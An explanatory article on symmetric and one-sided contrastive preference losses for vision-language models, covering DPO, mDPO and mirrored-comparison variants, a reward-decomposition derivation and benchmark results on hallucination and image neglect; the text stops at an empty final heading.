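# Symmetric and one-sided contrastive preference losses: how mirrored comparisons prevent learned biases

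## What do one-sided and symmetric preference losses compare?

A preference loss is a machine-learning objective that trains a model on comparisons rather than correct answers. Developers use such losses mostly late in a language model's training, when it already writes fluent text. People or other models mark the better of two candidate responses, and training shifts the model towards responses like the marked one. The loss is contrastive, which means its value depends on how far one candidate scores above the other.

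Researchers have since applied these losses to models that take images as well as text. For these models, a comparison can be between two responses to one image or between two images for one response. In a one-sided loss, the same image or response always wins. A symmetric loss adds the mirrored comparison, in which the losing image or response wins when paired with the response or image that matches it.

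### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of two candidates, one chosen and one rejected. In the plain text case there is a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. To turn such verdicts into something a model can learn from, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a probability model for paired contests that can also rate sports teams from their match results. Each candidate has a score, here the reward r, and the chance that one candidate beats the other depends on the difference:

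P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When z is the difference between two rewards, equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the chance.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way of using preference pairs, has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, and then train the language model to earn a high reward while a penalty holds it close to a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that does without the separate reward model. It starts from the same penalised problem, whose best solution has an exact formula:

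π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π is the trained model's probability of a response, π_ref is the reference model's, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the two together. The formula scales each response's reference probability up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is the partition function, the term that makes the scaled probabilities add up to one:

Z(x) = Σ over all y of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

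The sum runs over every response the model could possibly write, so nobody can compute it in practice. DPO gets round the difficulty by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

This is the implicit reward. Apart from the last term, it needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to the response. And the last term depends on the prompt alone, so for two responses to the same prompt it appears on both sides of the subtraction and drops out. What remains is the DPO loss:

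L = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

The difference inside the outer brackets is the margin. When training begins from the reference model, the two models are identical, the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin becomes about 0.14 and the loss about 0.63. The loss would be the same if the chosen response kept its original probability and the rejected one fell to a quarter of its original probability, because the loss depends only on the margin.

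### How an image enters the loss

A vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, LLaVA or Qwen-VL, takes images and text as input and produces text. Its builders typically use a connecting module to join a language model to a visual encoder, a network that converts a picture into numerical features. Such models caption pictures and answer questions about them, but they also hallucinate, which here means making statements about an image that the image does not support.

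DPO needs little change to handle images. The policy is conditioned on the image m as well as the prompt x, so π(y | x) becomes π(y | m, x). The model still assigns probabilities only to text. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments the model writes one after another), and the image can affect the loss only by changing these log-probabilities. The partition function becomes Z(m, x), which still cancels as long as both responses answer the same prompt about the same image.

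This is a response-side comparison, because the input stays fixed and the responses differ. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, added an input-side comparison, in which the response stays fixed and the images differ:

L = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | m⁺, x) / π_ref(y⁺ | m⁺, x) ] − β log [ π(y⁺ | m⁻, x) / π_ref(y⁺ | m⁻, x) ] )

The winning image m⁺ is the original photograph, and the losing image m⁻ is a random crop of it. This loss falls as the response becomes more probable given the original than given the crop, with each probability measured relative to the reference model's. The formula has the same form as the DPO loss, but its two terms have different inputs. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that the partition functions therefore do not cancel.

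### Two images, two answers, four combinations

A simplified example from *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) illustrates the possible comparisons. One image shows two flowers and the other shows one. The prompt for both is "How many flowers are there?", and the possible answers are "two flowers" and "one flower".

| | Answer: "two flowers" | Answer: "one flower" |
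|---|---|---|
| **Image with two flowers** | A (match) | B (mismatch) |
| **Image with one flower** | C (mismatch) | D (match) |

Each cell holds the implicit reward for that answer given that image. A well-grounded model should score A and D above B and C. Response-side comparisons are between cells in the same row, and input-side comparisons are between cells in the same column, which gives four comparisons in all.

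| Comparison | Held fixed | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-side (DPO) | image with two flowers | A: "two flowers" | B: "one flower" |
| Response-side, mirrored | image with one flower | D: "one flower" | C: "two flowers" |
| Input-side (image loss) | answer "two flowers" | A: image with two flowers | C: image with one flower |
| Input-side, mirrored | answer "one flower" | D: image with one flower | B: image with two flowers |

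In the response-side DPO comparison alone, the answer "two flowers" always beats "one flower". In the input-side comparison alone, the image with two flowers always beats the image with one. Both losses are one-sided. A symmetric loss adds the mirrored comparisons, in which "one flower" wins when the image shows one flower, and the image with one flower wins when the answer is "one flower". Each answer and each image then wins once and loses once, so a fixed preference for any of them lowers the loss in one comparison and raises it in the other.

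The term "one-sided" comes from *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), where it describes a loss that consistently favours one image of a pair. In the paper's own method, an image is preferred only when it is paired with the text that describes it.

A loss can compare along both rows and columns and still be one-sided. Wang and colleagues train on both kinds of comparison, which in the flower table are A over B and A over C. The matching pair in cell A wins both times, and neither comparison uses cell D. Their data could not supply cell D, because the mirrored comparison needs a second response that is right for the second image, and a cropped photograph comes with no answer of its own. Writing a comparison backwards does not create a new one, since "B loses to A" means the same as "A beats B". A new comparison needs a different input or, for the image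 loss, a different response.

Three methods use the mirrored comparisons in different combinations. At the core of the method by Liu and colleagues is the pair of rows. Writing A to D for the implicit rewards in the cells, their loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(A − B) − log σ(D − C)

which amounts to two ordinary DPO losses added together, one per image.

Wu and colleagues mirror the columns instead and add a condition with no image between the two images. One term raises the answer "two flowers" with the matching image above the same answer with no image, and a second raises the answer with no image above the answer with the contradictory image. The same two terms apply to "one flower", with the images swapped. Kim and Yoon mirror both rows and columns. Their loss adds the two DPO comparisons to two rankings, one for each answer, which place the matching image first, no image second and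 the contradictory image last. The rankings use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists.

The four comparisons in the table can also be made for a text-only model by replacing the two images with two instructions and using a response suited to each.

The grid is older than these losses. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests models on 400 such quartets, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score on a quartet only if it picks the right caption for both images (both rows), and the image score only if it picks the right image for both captions (both columns). The group score requires all four comparisons to be right. Separate scores are useful because a model can get both rows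 right and still get a column wrong. Suppose that a model gives the flower cells A, B, C and D the scores 10, 9, 1 and 2. Both rows are right, since 10 is higher than 9 and 2 is higher than 1. The column for "one flower" is wrong, since the image with two flowers scores 9 and the image with one flower scores only 2. A symmetric loss trains a model to satisfy the same inequalities that Winoground tests.

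### Other meanings of "symmetric"

Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a property of the loss curve. In work on mislabelled data, a loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every margin z. This is the definition in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019); a later paper, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026), gives the version for many classes, in which the losses for all possible labels of an example must add up to a constant. The attraction is robustness. If a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the average loss at margin z becomes

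(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(z) + εK

If fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the loss on the noisy labels is a positive multiple of the clean loss plus a constant, so the model that minimizes the loss on the noisy labels also minimizes it on the clean ones.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to preference training. Its method, SymPO, is different from SymMPO, the method of Liu and colleagues. The paper extends the guarantee to errors that favour one side, such as those of an annotator who prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3's regardless of quality. The logistic loss in DPO is not symmetric in this noise-robust sense because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is not constant. The sum is about 1.39 at a margin of zero and about 5.01 at a margin of five. The two meanings of "symmetric" are therefore independent.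 SymMPO mirrors its comparisons but builds them from this logistic loss. SymPO uses a symmetric loss curve but compares two responses to a single prompt, without a second prompt for which the preference is reversed.

A closer relative is the training loss of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with texts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls it a symmetric cross-entropy loss. For a batch of N images and their N texts, CLIP computes a similarity score for each of the N × N combinations. One term of the loss trains the model to find the right text for each image, and the other trains it to find the right image for each text. The final loss is the average of the two terms (see also *SLIP*, 2025).

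When N is two, the grid is the flower table, and CLIP's loss contains all four of its comparisons. The loss is therefore symmetric in the mirrored sense too, although the "symmetric" in its name refers to the two directions, from image to text and from text to image. CLIP scores the similarity between a summary of the image and a summary of the text, and it writes no responses. The preference losses compare the probabilities with which a model would write a response, measured against a reference model. CLIP was trained in batches of 32,768 pairs, so most of its mismatches are between unrelated images and texts, whereas the preference methods use two images chosen to resemble each other.

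The "Sym" in *SymDPO* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) stands for "symbol demonstration", not symmetry. The method shows a vision-language model several worked examples before the real question. It replaces the answers in those examples with meaningless strings, such as "rhondda" for "narrow" and "odwyer" for "wide", so that the model has to use the example images to work out which string fits. The loss is ordinary response-side DPO.

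## What biases can a one-sided loss teach, and how are they detected?

Suppose a model trains only on the comparison in which "two flowers" beats "one flower". It can lower its loss by learning to count flowers, or by raising the probability of "two flowers" for every image. The second method is a response-only bias, a score that a response receives whatever image comes with it. If the model trains only on the image comparison, it can lower its loss by learning which image fits the answer, or by learning an input-only bias, which gives ordinary answers low probabilities whenever an image resembles the losing one.

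Real training sets contain thousands of different pairs, so neither bias lowers the loss unless the winners have something in common, which they often do. For example, chosen responses may be more cautious or better phrased than rejected ones, and the losing images may all be crops.

### Favouring the wording of chosen answers

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference between two responses into a text part and an image part:

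log π(y⁺ | m, x) − log π(y⁻ | m, x) = Δ_text + Δ_image

Δ_text = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)

Δ_image = log [ π(y⁺ | m, x) / π(y⁺ | x) ] − log [ π(y⁻ | m, x) / π(y⁻ | x) ]

The text part is the model's preference without an image, and the image part is the change in that preference when the image is added. DPO's margin is β times the sum of the two parts, minus β times the same sum for the reference model. Increasing either part by 2 therefore lowers the loss by the same amount. The two parts have different effects only when the image changes. If the text part is 2 and the image part is always zero, the model assigns "two flowers" about seven times the probability of "one flower" for both photographs. If the text part is zero, the preference comes from the image and can reverse with a different image.

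In 2024, Wang and colleagues looked for this bias by training a model with and without images. They used ordinary DPO to train two copies of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a set of 80,000 comparisons collected from 12 vision-language models. Both copies received the same questions and responses, but only one received the images. The researchers then tested both on MMHalBench, a benchmark of questions about images on which GPT-4 grades each answer from zero to six. The copy trained without images scored about as well as the other, or slightly better.

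Wang and colleagues use the term "unconditional preference" for the problem of a model learning which response to prefer without making the preference depend on the image. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the images in the training data added little to the benchmark score. The copy trained with images may still have used them when answering, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways. There was also little improvement to explain, because DPO with images raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28.

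The training data, as well as the loss, may contribute to these biases. Wu and colleagues point out that the two responses in a preference pair often differ more in wording and style than in what they claim about the image. When wording alone is enough to identify the preferred response, the model can learn the comparison without using the image. Collecting more pairs of the same type doesn't help much, and Wang and colleagues found that standard DPO did not improve as they added data.

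Their own method, mDPO, adds two terms to the response comparison:

L = L_response + L_image + L_anchor

The image term is the input-side comparison from the previous section. Both sides have the same response, so its wording cannot decide the winner. The default method makes the losing image by "randomly cropping less than 20%" of the original. This description doesn't make clear whether the model receives the cropped piece or the rest of the image.

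The anchor term deals with a separate problem, likelihood displacement. Under DPO, the probability of the chosen response can fall during training as long as the rejected one falls faster. The anchor penalises such a fall directly:

L_anchor = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | m⁺, x) / π_ref(y⁺ | m⁺, x) ] − δ )

With δ at its default of zero, this term pushes the chosen response to be more probable than it was under the reference model.

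Wang and colleagues compared mDPO with DPO on Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same data and settings for both. The Object HalBench column below gives the share of responses that mention an object absent from the image. The last column gives the share of objects in AMBER's images that the model mentions.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench hallucination rate | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
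|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, untrained on preferences | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained on preferences | 2.19 | 57% | 53.6–54.7% | 34.7–36.4% | 51.0–51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

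The ranges for untrained LLaVA cover both the paper's own test results and the figures it reports from earlier work. The model's MMHalBench figures come from the paper's own tests.

Compared with LLaVA before training, DPO raised the hallucination rate on MMHalBench and mDPO lowered it slightly. The gains on the other two benchmarks were larger. Some of Bunny's improvement may come from less complete answers, since they included fewer of the objects present. Even so, when domain experts compared Bunny's MMHalBench answers, they preferred DPO's answer in only 11% of cases.

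The image comparison accounts for more of the gain than the anchor. Removing the image comparison raised Bunny's MMHalBench hallucination rate from 42% to 53%, while removing the anchor raised it to 48%. Bunny's score changed most on questions with a false premise about the image, which a model relying on the question alone would tend to accept. It scored 0.83 on these questions before preference training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Its score on questions about attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and to 3.08 with mDPO.

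### Neglect that predates preference training

A model may neglect images even before training with any preference loss. Wu and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. Low perplexity means that the model assigns a text high probability. They drew 1,000 random examples from CounterCurate, a collection of paired images that differ in a specific way, such as a dog in one and a cat in the other. For each caption, they measured perplexity with the matching image, the contradictory image and no image.

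On average, captions were easiest to predict with no image, harder with a mismatched image, and hardest with the matching one. The images therefore changed the predictions, but in the wrong direction. A model that ignored images would have predicted the captions equally well with either image. Vision-language models usually write longer answers about images than these short captions, which may be why any image made a short caption less likely. That wouldn't explain why the matching image made it least likely.

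Wu and colleagues tested a base model before preference training, so DPO did not cause the weakness they found. DPO can still leave it in place, because it measures rewards relative to the starting model, called the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a caption a log-probability of −42 with the matching image and −40 with the contradictory one, and training moves these to −41.5 and −40.5. The image comparison now has a positive margin and a lower loss, but the model still assigns the caption a higher probability with the wrong image.

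Using 200 samples, Feng and colleagues compared LLaVA's internal representations of original images with those of images from which they had removed key content. The two sets largely overlapped in the base model and still did after DPO.

### Rejecting images that look altered

mDPO's image comparison removes wording as a clue and introduces another one: every losing image is a crop, and no winning image is. Other methods leave different traces. *CHiP* (2025) tests losing images made by adding noise or cropping, *AdaViP* (2025) removes key objects from the picture, and Feng and colleagues mask random patches. In each case, a model could in principle identify the loser without reading the response.

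Wu and colleagues argue that models learn to reject "unrealistic" images without examining the details that the text describes. They have the same worry about pairs of complete images, because editing software made most of the contrasting images and may have left visible differences in style. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, make a similar argument about images from text-to-image generators, which often change the whole scene along with the detail in question. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that separates the examples, and a change of style is simpler than a missing object. *DA-DPO* (2026) reports a related tendency in multimodal preference training, where models overfit to easy pairs and learn less and less from hard ones.

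The evidence that models learn this shortcut is indirect. Wu and colleagues compared benchmark scores with and without the mirrored half of their loss. But the mirrored half also gives the model a second correct response to learn from, which could change the scores even if no shortcut was removed. Deng and colleagues found that their model ranked pairs less accurately during training when the second image was a careful local edit than when it was a newly generated picture. This fits the idea that generated pictures offer easy clues. But their loss compared two responses, with both images present on each side, so the model could not have lowered it by rejecting a picture for its looks. The generated pictures may instead have made the wrong response more obviously wrong.

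The same paper contains scores on R-Bench, which tests models on distorted images. If mDPO's image comparison taught models to reject damaged pictures, these scores would probably fall. Training LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with mDPO on generated-image data raised its score from 55.96 to 60.40. LLaVA-OneVision's score fell from 66.16 to 63.03 with mDPO, but it fell almost as much, to 63.23, with ordinary DPO, which has no image comparison.

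Answer scores are a poor way to find a bias that depends only on the input. Suppose a model subtracts 3 from the reward of both flower answers whenever an image looks edited. Given an edited picture of one flower, it still ranks "one flower" above "two flowers" by the same margin, so it still answers correctly. The bias shows up only when someone compares the reward for the same response across two images. The model cannot lower the probability of every possible response to an image, since the probabilities must add up to one, but it can lower those of ordinary descriptions and shift the probability to text that the training data never contains. The bias is harmful because the loss falls while the model learns nothing about whether image and response match.

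A direct test would use a response that is equally true of both images. A researcher could train a model on the one-sided image loss, then trim a strip of empty background from a photograph and measure how the reward for the response "two flowers" changes. If the untrimmed photograph consistently received a higher reward across many such pairs, and by a wider margin than before training, the model would have learned to penalise the trimming itself. A short literature search found no such test, so the edited-image shortcut remains a plausible hypothesis.

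The closest measurement is of a bias against images as evidence. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained a model with DPO on 1,834 pairs in which the chosen response was factual and the rejected response was supported by a misleading image, so the image-backed answer always lost. The paper tested the model before and after training by giving it a text and an image that conflicted. Before training, the model favored whichever came second, by 69 points when that was the text and by 68 points when it was the image.

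After training, the model's lean towards the image shrank slightly in one order, and its lean towards the text grew in the other. It followed misleading images less often overall, but it had not become more balanced. This is consistent with the training having taught it to discount images in general. According to the paper, a better objective may need to account for preferences in both directions.

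### Removing an input

Wang and colleagues removed images from training. A more common check, the blind test, removes them when the model answers. Wu and colleagues used it to rank benchmarks by how far a model's score drops without images. Only about 4% of the ScienceQA score depends on images, so a gain on ScienceQA is weak evidence that a training method improved the model's use of them.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to separate two possible causes of a high blind score. One is knowledge from earlier training, which lets a model estimate a refrigerator's height without seeing the refrigerator. The other is a pattern in the benchmark itself. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth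 questions that include them. An ordinary blind test can miss such patterns because the model has had no chance to learn them.

The diagnostic splits a benchmark's questions into groups, usually five, and fine-tunes a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in all but one group. It then tests the model on the held-out group, and repeats the process until every group has been held out. The difference between the model's scores before and after fine-tuning measures how much it learned from the benchmark's text alone.

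| Benchmark | Text-only score before | Text-only score after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

MMMU, which asks college-level questions, illustrates the difference between the two causes. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, yet fine-tuning Qwen on the other questions barely changed its score. Blind success on MMMU therefore comes mostly from existing knowledge. VSI-Bench questions, however, contain patterns that a model can learn. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions built from the same templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who looked only at the first number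 could mistake the gain for better spatial reasoning.

Brown and colleagues audit benchmarks, but their procedure would also work on preference data. A text-only model could train on some of the pairs and guess the chosen response in the rest. Accuracy well above 50% would reveal a pattern that a model could learn as a response-only bias. The equivalent test for an image loss would use a classifier that sees the two images without the response. If the losing images are crops, the classifier would probably do very well. High accuracy would show that a shortcut is available, but a model trained on the pairs may not have learned it.

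### Swapping an input

Removing an input can also make a model look less biased than it is, because an empty image or instruction may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model can fail for that reason alone. Replacing the input with a different valid one avoids this problem because it gives the model an ordinary task with a different right answer.

Robot policies are a clear example. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first deleted the instructions from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Then they kept the scenes but wrote new instructions for other feasible tasks, such as picking up an object that had been part of the background. The last two columns show how often each policy completed the new task and how often it completed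 the training task instead.

| Policy | Original instruction | No instruction | New instruction: new task done | New instruction: old task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |

π0 seems to depend heavily on language in the missing-instruction test, but when given new instructions, it completed the old task more than four times as often as the new one. The scene alone evidently triggered the old behaviour in many cases. In a separate experiment, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scene, and average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

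The neglected input here is the text, whereas in mDPO's case it was the image. These policies also learned by imitating demonstrations, so their failures are not evidence about preference losses themselves. Their data has a similar flaw, though. Developers usually record only a few tasks in each scene, so a policy can infer the task from the scene without using the instruction. In the one LIBERO suite where the scene stays fixed and the instruction determines the goal, all three policies succeeded about 10% of the time or less without the instruction.

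*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models by swapping the image. Its PriVE-Bench pairs ordinary pictures with altered ones that contradict a common expectation, such as a bird with an unusual number of wings. The benchmark has 1,469 altered images and covers missing objects, counting, fashion, common objects and brain scans. The scoring sorts answers into those that match the picture, those that match the expectation, and those that are unclear.

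All eight models tested did worse on the altered images. GPT-5 fell from 78.3% to 46.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The companies that make them have since released newer models. Among the open models, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 81.3% to 31.6%. In most errors, the model gave the expected answer, which made up 51% to 69% of responses to the altered images. Unclear answers never exceeded 9%.

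Difficulty in seeing the altered detail does not fully explain the errors. Sun and colleagues also supplied crops and enlarged views of the relevant area, which helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had an average effect close to zero across all eight models. The test is deliberately severe, since its prompts mention the usual expectation before asking the question, and the editing may have left artefacts. It also measures the combined result of every stage of training, so attributing the errors to a particular preference loss would require running the test before and after training with that loss.

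### Requiring both answers in a pair to be right

PriVE-Bench scores the two images of a pair separately, so its averages don't show how often a model got both right. Paired accuracy measures this by giving credit only when both answers are correct. If the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" for one image and "no" for the other, a model that ignores the images gives the same answer twice. It scores 50% when each answer counts separately and zero on paired accuracy. Random guessing also scores 50% on single answers, but 25% on pairs.

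MMVP, a benchmark that Tong and colleagues published in 2024, uses this rule. Each pair contains two visibly different images that CLIP encodes as nearly alike, and a model earns credit only if it answers correctly about both. Winoground's text score, described in the previous section, applies the same principle to captions.

HallusionBench's question accuracy requires a model to answer the same question correctly for every image that goes with it, which tests whether the model neglects the image. Its figure accuracy requires correct answers to every question about one image, which tests for a tendency to say "yes" to everything. In tests by Deng and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision answered 53.8% of single questions correctly before preference training, but its question accuracy and figure accuracy were both 25.0%. DPO training on the generated-image data raised these to 31.7% and 31.0%, so preference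 training does not always make a model neglect images more.

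## Why does the mirrored comparison cancel a bias?

A fixed preference for one answer raises the loss in the mirrored comparison by more than it lowers the loss in the original one, as a short derivation shows. The derivation does not come from a published paper, but *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about pairs of medical images.

### Splitting the reward into three parts

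Take the reward in each cell of the flower table to be β log [ π(y | m, x) / π_ref(y | m, x) ], the part of the implicit reward that the losses actually compute. It has three parts:

r(m, y) = g(m) + h(y) + s(m, y)

Here the input-only part g depends only on the image, the response-only part h depends only on the answer, and the match term s depends on the combination. We make the split unique by requiring s to sum to zero along every row and every column. In a two-by-two table, s then has one value for both matches and the negative of that value for both mismatches.

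Four numbers now describe the whole table. The average of the four rewards is k. The response-only part is u higher for "two flowers" than for "one flower", and the input-only part is v higher for the image with two flowers than for the other image. The match term is d higher for matches than for mismatches.

| | Answer: "two flowers" | Answer: "one flower" |
|---|---|---|
| **Image with two flowers** | A = k + (d + u + v)/2 | B = k + (−d − u + v)/2 |
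| **Image with one flower** | C = k + (−d + u − v)/2 | D = k + (d − u − v)/2 |

This form fits any four rewards, because anyone who knows A, B, C and D can solve for the other numbers. For example, d = (A − B − C + D)/2. Subtracting the cells gives the margins of the four comparisons:

A − B = d + u (response-side)

D − C = d − u (response-side, mirrored)

A − C = d + v (input-side)

D − B = d − v (input-side, mirrored)

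A bias therefore adds to one margin and subtracts the same amount from the mirrored margin, while the match term adds to all four. All four rankings are right only if d is larger than the absolute value of each bias. The scores 10, 9, 1 and 2 from the earlier Winoground example give d = 1, u = 0 and v = 8, so both response-side margins are 1, but the input-side margins are 9 and −7. That model has no fixed preference between the answers but a strong one between the images, which is why it got both rows right and one column wrong.

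### A low loss without any match

Training on ordinary DPO plus a one-sided image loss, as mDPO does, gives this total for the flower table:

L = −log σ(d + u) − log σ(d + v)

Suppose the model learns nothing about which answer goes with which image, so d is zero, but u and v both reach 4. Each loss is then 0.018, and the total has fallen from 1.39 at the start of training to 0.04. Relative to the average, the rewards are A = 4, B = 0, C = 0 and D = −4. The model gets both training comparisons right, since A is above B and C. But given the image with one flower, its reward for "two flowers" is 4 higher than its reward for "one flower".

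The image loss does not correct the response-only bias, because u does not appear in it. It can help indirectly by raising d, and the improvement that Wang and colleagues measured with mDPO suggests that real training raises d somewhat. But at any value of d, a larger u lowers the first loss and a larger v lowers the second. The result depends on which of the three numbers the model can change most easily. If chosen answers have a recognisable style, u may be much easier to change than d.

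### Why the mirror costs more than the bias saves

With the mirrored response-side comparison, the loss is

L = −log σ(d + u) − log σ(d − u)

The logistic loss −log σ(z) is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards everywhere. The average of a convex curve's values at two points is never lower than its value at the midpoint. The midpoint of d + u and d − u is d, so

L ≥ −2 log σ(d)

and the two sides are equal only when u is zero. For any fixed d, the symmetric loss is therefore lowest when there is no bias. Multiplying out the two logistic terms leads to the same conclusion:

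L = log [ 1 + e^(−2d) + e^(−d) (e^u + e^(−u)) ]

The bias enters only through e^u + e^(−u), which is smallest at u = 0 and grows in both directions.

| Match gap d | Bias u | One-sided loss | Symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 4.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.71 |

The second and fourth rows have the same one-sided loss, although the model in the second row has learned nothing about flowers. Their symmetric losses are 4.04 and 0.71. Adding a bias of 2 to a match gap of 2 lowers the one-sided loss from 0.13 to 0.018 but raises the symmetric loss from 0.25 to 0.71.

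If d is zero, the symmetric loss can never be lower than 1.39, its value before training. A loss below 1.39 on a mirrored pair therefore means that the model has learned something about the combination of image and answer. The one-sided loss can fall even if the model has learned nothing about that combination.

### Mirrored rows and mirrored columns

The two response-side margins add up to 2d, and so do the two input-side margins, but the two pairs penalise different biases. In a response-side comparison, the image's score v appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels, so the loss penalises only u. Input-side comparisons penalise v instead, because u cancels in the same way.

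"Cancel" describes two different effects. When the rows are mirrored, a preference for one answer appears as +u in one comparison and −u in the other, and the loss pushes it back towards zero. When the columns are mirrored, the same preference is absent from both comparisons, so the loss has no effect on it. Wu and colleagues, who mirror the columns, write that their loss avoids the shortcuts of rejecting either the image or the text. The algebra supports this, but the loss reduces an image preference and has no effect on a text preference.

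The distinction matters to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, who train models to answer questions about microscope slides of tumour tissue. Their method, Pair-DPO, takes two real slides of the same type of cancer from the same hospital or other source, and asks the same question about both. One pathology report might record necrosis (dead tissue) as present and the other as absent. The loss compares the two slides for the answer "present" and again for the answer "absent", which makes it a pair of mirrored columns:

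L = −½ log σ( β [ r(present, slide A) − r(present, slide B) ] ) − ½ log σ( β [ r(absent, slide B) − r(absent, slide A) ] )

In their notation, r is the log-ratio without the factor β. They split r into a part that depends only on what the slides share (the question, the cancer type and the source of the tissue) and a remainder. The shared part cancels within each comparison, but they point out that with mirrored rows, an answer preference cancels only when the two comparisons are added.

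Zhang and colleagues argue that a loss should neither reward nor penalise a preference for common answers, because that preference is useful in medicine. A pathologist also starts from how common each diagnosis is. Without seeing any slides, the language model Qwen3-32B correctly answered 41% of the four-option questions in their benchmark, where random guessing would get 25%. Their objection to mirrored rows has less force when training starts from a model that already has this preference. Rewards measure change from the reference model, so mirrored rows discourage a new answer preference without penalising the existing one.

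They also compared the two mirrors on ordinary photographs, using NaturalBench, a benchmark that pairs one question with two images that call for different answers. They trained eight vision-language models with each loss on the same 1,886 pairs. One measure was sensitivity, the total change in a model's answer probabilities when one image replaces the other (at most 2). Mirrored columns gave higher sensitivity than mirrored rows on all eight models. The difference was large for LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.91 against 0.71) and small for Qwen3-VL-8B (1.28 against 1.26).

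The other measure was group accuracy, which gives credit only if a model answers two questions correctly for both images. Mirrored columns did better on seven of the eight models, but the confidence intervals overlapped every time, and the results for mirrored rows came from a single training run per model. The experiment didn't measure u or v, so it doesn't show that differences in bias caused the differences in score.

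Mirroring both rows and columns, as Kim and Yoon do, can penalise both biases. Adding a one-sided term to a symmetric loss can bring a bias back. The full loss of Liu and colleagues includes an ordinary DPO comparison as well as the mirrored rows. In that comparison, the rejected response is a text that a language model wrote from false claims about the image, and this text is never used as the chosen response. A style common to the rejected texts could therefore still lead to a response-only bias, though the chosen texts come from the same rewriting process, which should make the styles similar.

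### Two losses or one sigmoid

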